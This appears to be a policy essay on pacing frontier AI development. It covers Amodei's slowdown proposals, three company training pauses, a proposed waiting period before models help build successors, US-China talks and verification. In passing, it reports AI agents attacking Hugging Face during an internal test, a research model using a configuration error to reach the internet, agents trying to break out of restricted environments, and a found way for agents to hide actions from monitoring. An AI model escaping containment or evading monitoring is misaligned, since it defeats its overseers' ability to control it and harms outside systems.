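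Amodei proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

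Amodei's main rivals responded favorably to his call for a slowdown. Altman agreed that the industry should go slower and promised to admit evaluators too, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said Amodei was right. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public.

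Withholding a model from the public could prevent customers from misusing it, but it wouldn't slow down a company using the model to build the next one. It also wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents in an internal test.

The American and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, were hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's support for chip restrictions made it easier to read the essay that way. Restrictions may be the only way to slow a rival who won't agree to slow down, but they also give that rival a reason to doubt that the aim is safety.

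### Three pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August 2026. For two weeks, it had stopped *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* gives two triggers, the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

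A month later a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses, so the pause also helped protect people outside the company. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the length of the pause at 11 days.

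In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's *pretraining* from November to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay did not follow a particular incident. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the time helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. The company had begun to confine its most sensitive models to computers that few people could use.

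| Company and date | Trigger | Length | Main use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Stronger test environments and more monitoring |
| OpenAI, September | A model reached the internet | About 11 days | Attempts to break out, then repairs |
| Anthropic, November | No particular incident | At least six weeks | Security repairs, staff moves and alignment work |

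These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop part of its work for weeks and do something useful in the meantime. The 18,000 repairs are harder to interpret, because a count doesn't separate trivial flaws from serious ones, but such a large number suggests that security had fallen behind.

None of the pauses stopped all AI research. OpenAI continued smaller training runs in August, and Anthropic continued small-scale research in November. Six weeks is also only about a ninth of the shortest delay Amodei hopes for, which is one year. On METR's trend, the length of task that AI can complete grows by about a quarter in six weeks.

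The companies also acted separately. Altman said in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". A short pause is much easier than a long one. Staff can do postponed maintenance, customers can keep using the existing models, and rivals have little time to pull ahead. After a year, the maintenance would be finished and the lead might be gone. It is hard to judge from these cases how patient investors would be. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay, but the delay was only six weeks and other news may have moved the price.

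Biologists once managed a longer, coordinated pause. In July 1974 a group of leading scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied until scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules in February 1975. But the pause covered only a few kinds of experiment, relatively few laboratories could do them, and hardly any money was at stake, whereas AI companies would have to give up far more.

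### A speed limit on self-improvement

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws that would bind every leading company. One proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve the next one. Humans would have time to study the model before it helped build a successor, and an official agency could extend the wait.

A fixed wait matters more as progress gets faster. Suppose only the newest model can build its successor, the first generation takes 120 days to do so, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before.

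| Waiting period | Time for six generations | Time for the sixth alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 236 days | Under 4 days |
| 14 days | 320 days | 18 days |
| 75 days | 686 days | 79 days |

Without a wait, people would have less than four days to examine the fifth model before it produced the sixth. A 75-day wait would give them 11 weeks and spread the six generations over nearly two years, about what Amodei hopes to gain. In practice, developers could keep using the previous model to improve AI during the wait, so the wait would delay them less than this.

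Anthropic is trying a wait of only 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop. Häggström is right that 14 days is little time to understand a new kind of model, but Anthropic can still use the trial to learn whether staff can keep a model out of one kind of research while using it for others.

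That may be difficult, because Anthropic exempts work on safety and security. For example, a better way to make a model follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful for research. Staff who wanted to finish sooner would have a reason to describe such work as safety research.

Amodei also wants officials to be able to stop a company from training, using or releasing a model that poses unacceptable risks. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that this would make the regulator a single point of failure, and that established companies with many lawyers could shape the rules to keep out competitors. Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare small firms, but the regulator could still be wrong. Wrongly delaying a model would usually be easier to reverse than wrongly allowing one, which is a reason to give the regulator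 this power and let companies appeal.

Companies that want to slow down together without such a law may also be blocked by competition law. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products, with good reason, since they could use a joint slowdown to keep prices high. Amodei suggests limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

### What governments have agreed

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its terms include internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and none of those measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. An auditor could still make a later slowdown easier, because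 the company would already be used to letting outsiders check its claims.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the United States and China agreed in late September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before a summit in Shenzhen that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue's aims included preventing misunderstandings, sharing good methods for testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and setting up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

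After the summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, so neither country could easily hold the other to it. Trump also said at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

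The dialogue is therefore a way to manage accidents between two countries that are still racing. An incident channel would be useful anyway. If American agents attacked a Chinese hospital by mistake, Beijing would need to know quickly that nobody had ordered it. OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents in July, which shows how hard it could be to establish this quickly. Some politicians want much more, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, who called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The president's position makes either unlikely for now.

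### Checking that others have slowed down

A coordinated slowdown needs verification, and Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to provide it inside companies. He compares them to the officials regulators place inside some banks. The evaluators could see, for example, whether staff had used a new model for research during the waiting period.

Evaluators can check only what a company shows them. According to thezvi, the laboratories have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. Outsiders also learn of developments late. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had restarted training on 1 October. The day before that announcement, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research revealed that they had found a way for OpenAI's agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its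 production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

Verification between countries would be harder, though rivals have managed it before. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 1987 treaty that let American and Soviet inspectors onto each other's missile sites. The treaty banned a whole class of land-based missiles, and for 13 years each side kept inspectors outside a missile plant in the other's country. Missiles are large enough for inspectors to count as they leave a factory. The closest equivalent for AI is the data centre, which is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. But inspectors can't tell from its electricity use whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

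A limit on computing power would be easier to check than a limit on research, but it would weaken as algorithms improved. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, then after two years a training run at the legal maximum would match one that originally needed nine times as much. Negotiators would have to lower the maximum to a ninth of its original value to keep AI from advancing, and a rule that gets stricter every year is hard to sustain.

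Faster technology would also give inspectors less time to catch cheating. Suppose a secret project takes 12 months and inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing it in any month. Their chance of finding it before it finishes is 1 − 0.9^12, or 72%. If AI lets the same project finish in a tenth of the time, the chance drops to 1 − 0.9^1.2, or 12%. A verification system would therefore have a much better chance of working if countries set it up before an intelligence explosion than if they tried to build it during one.
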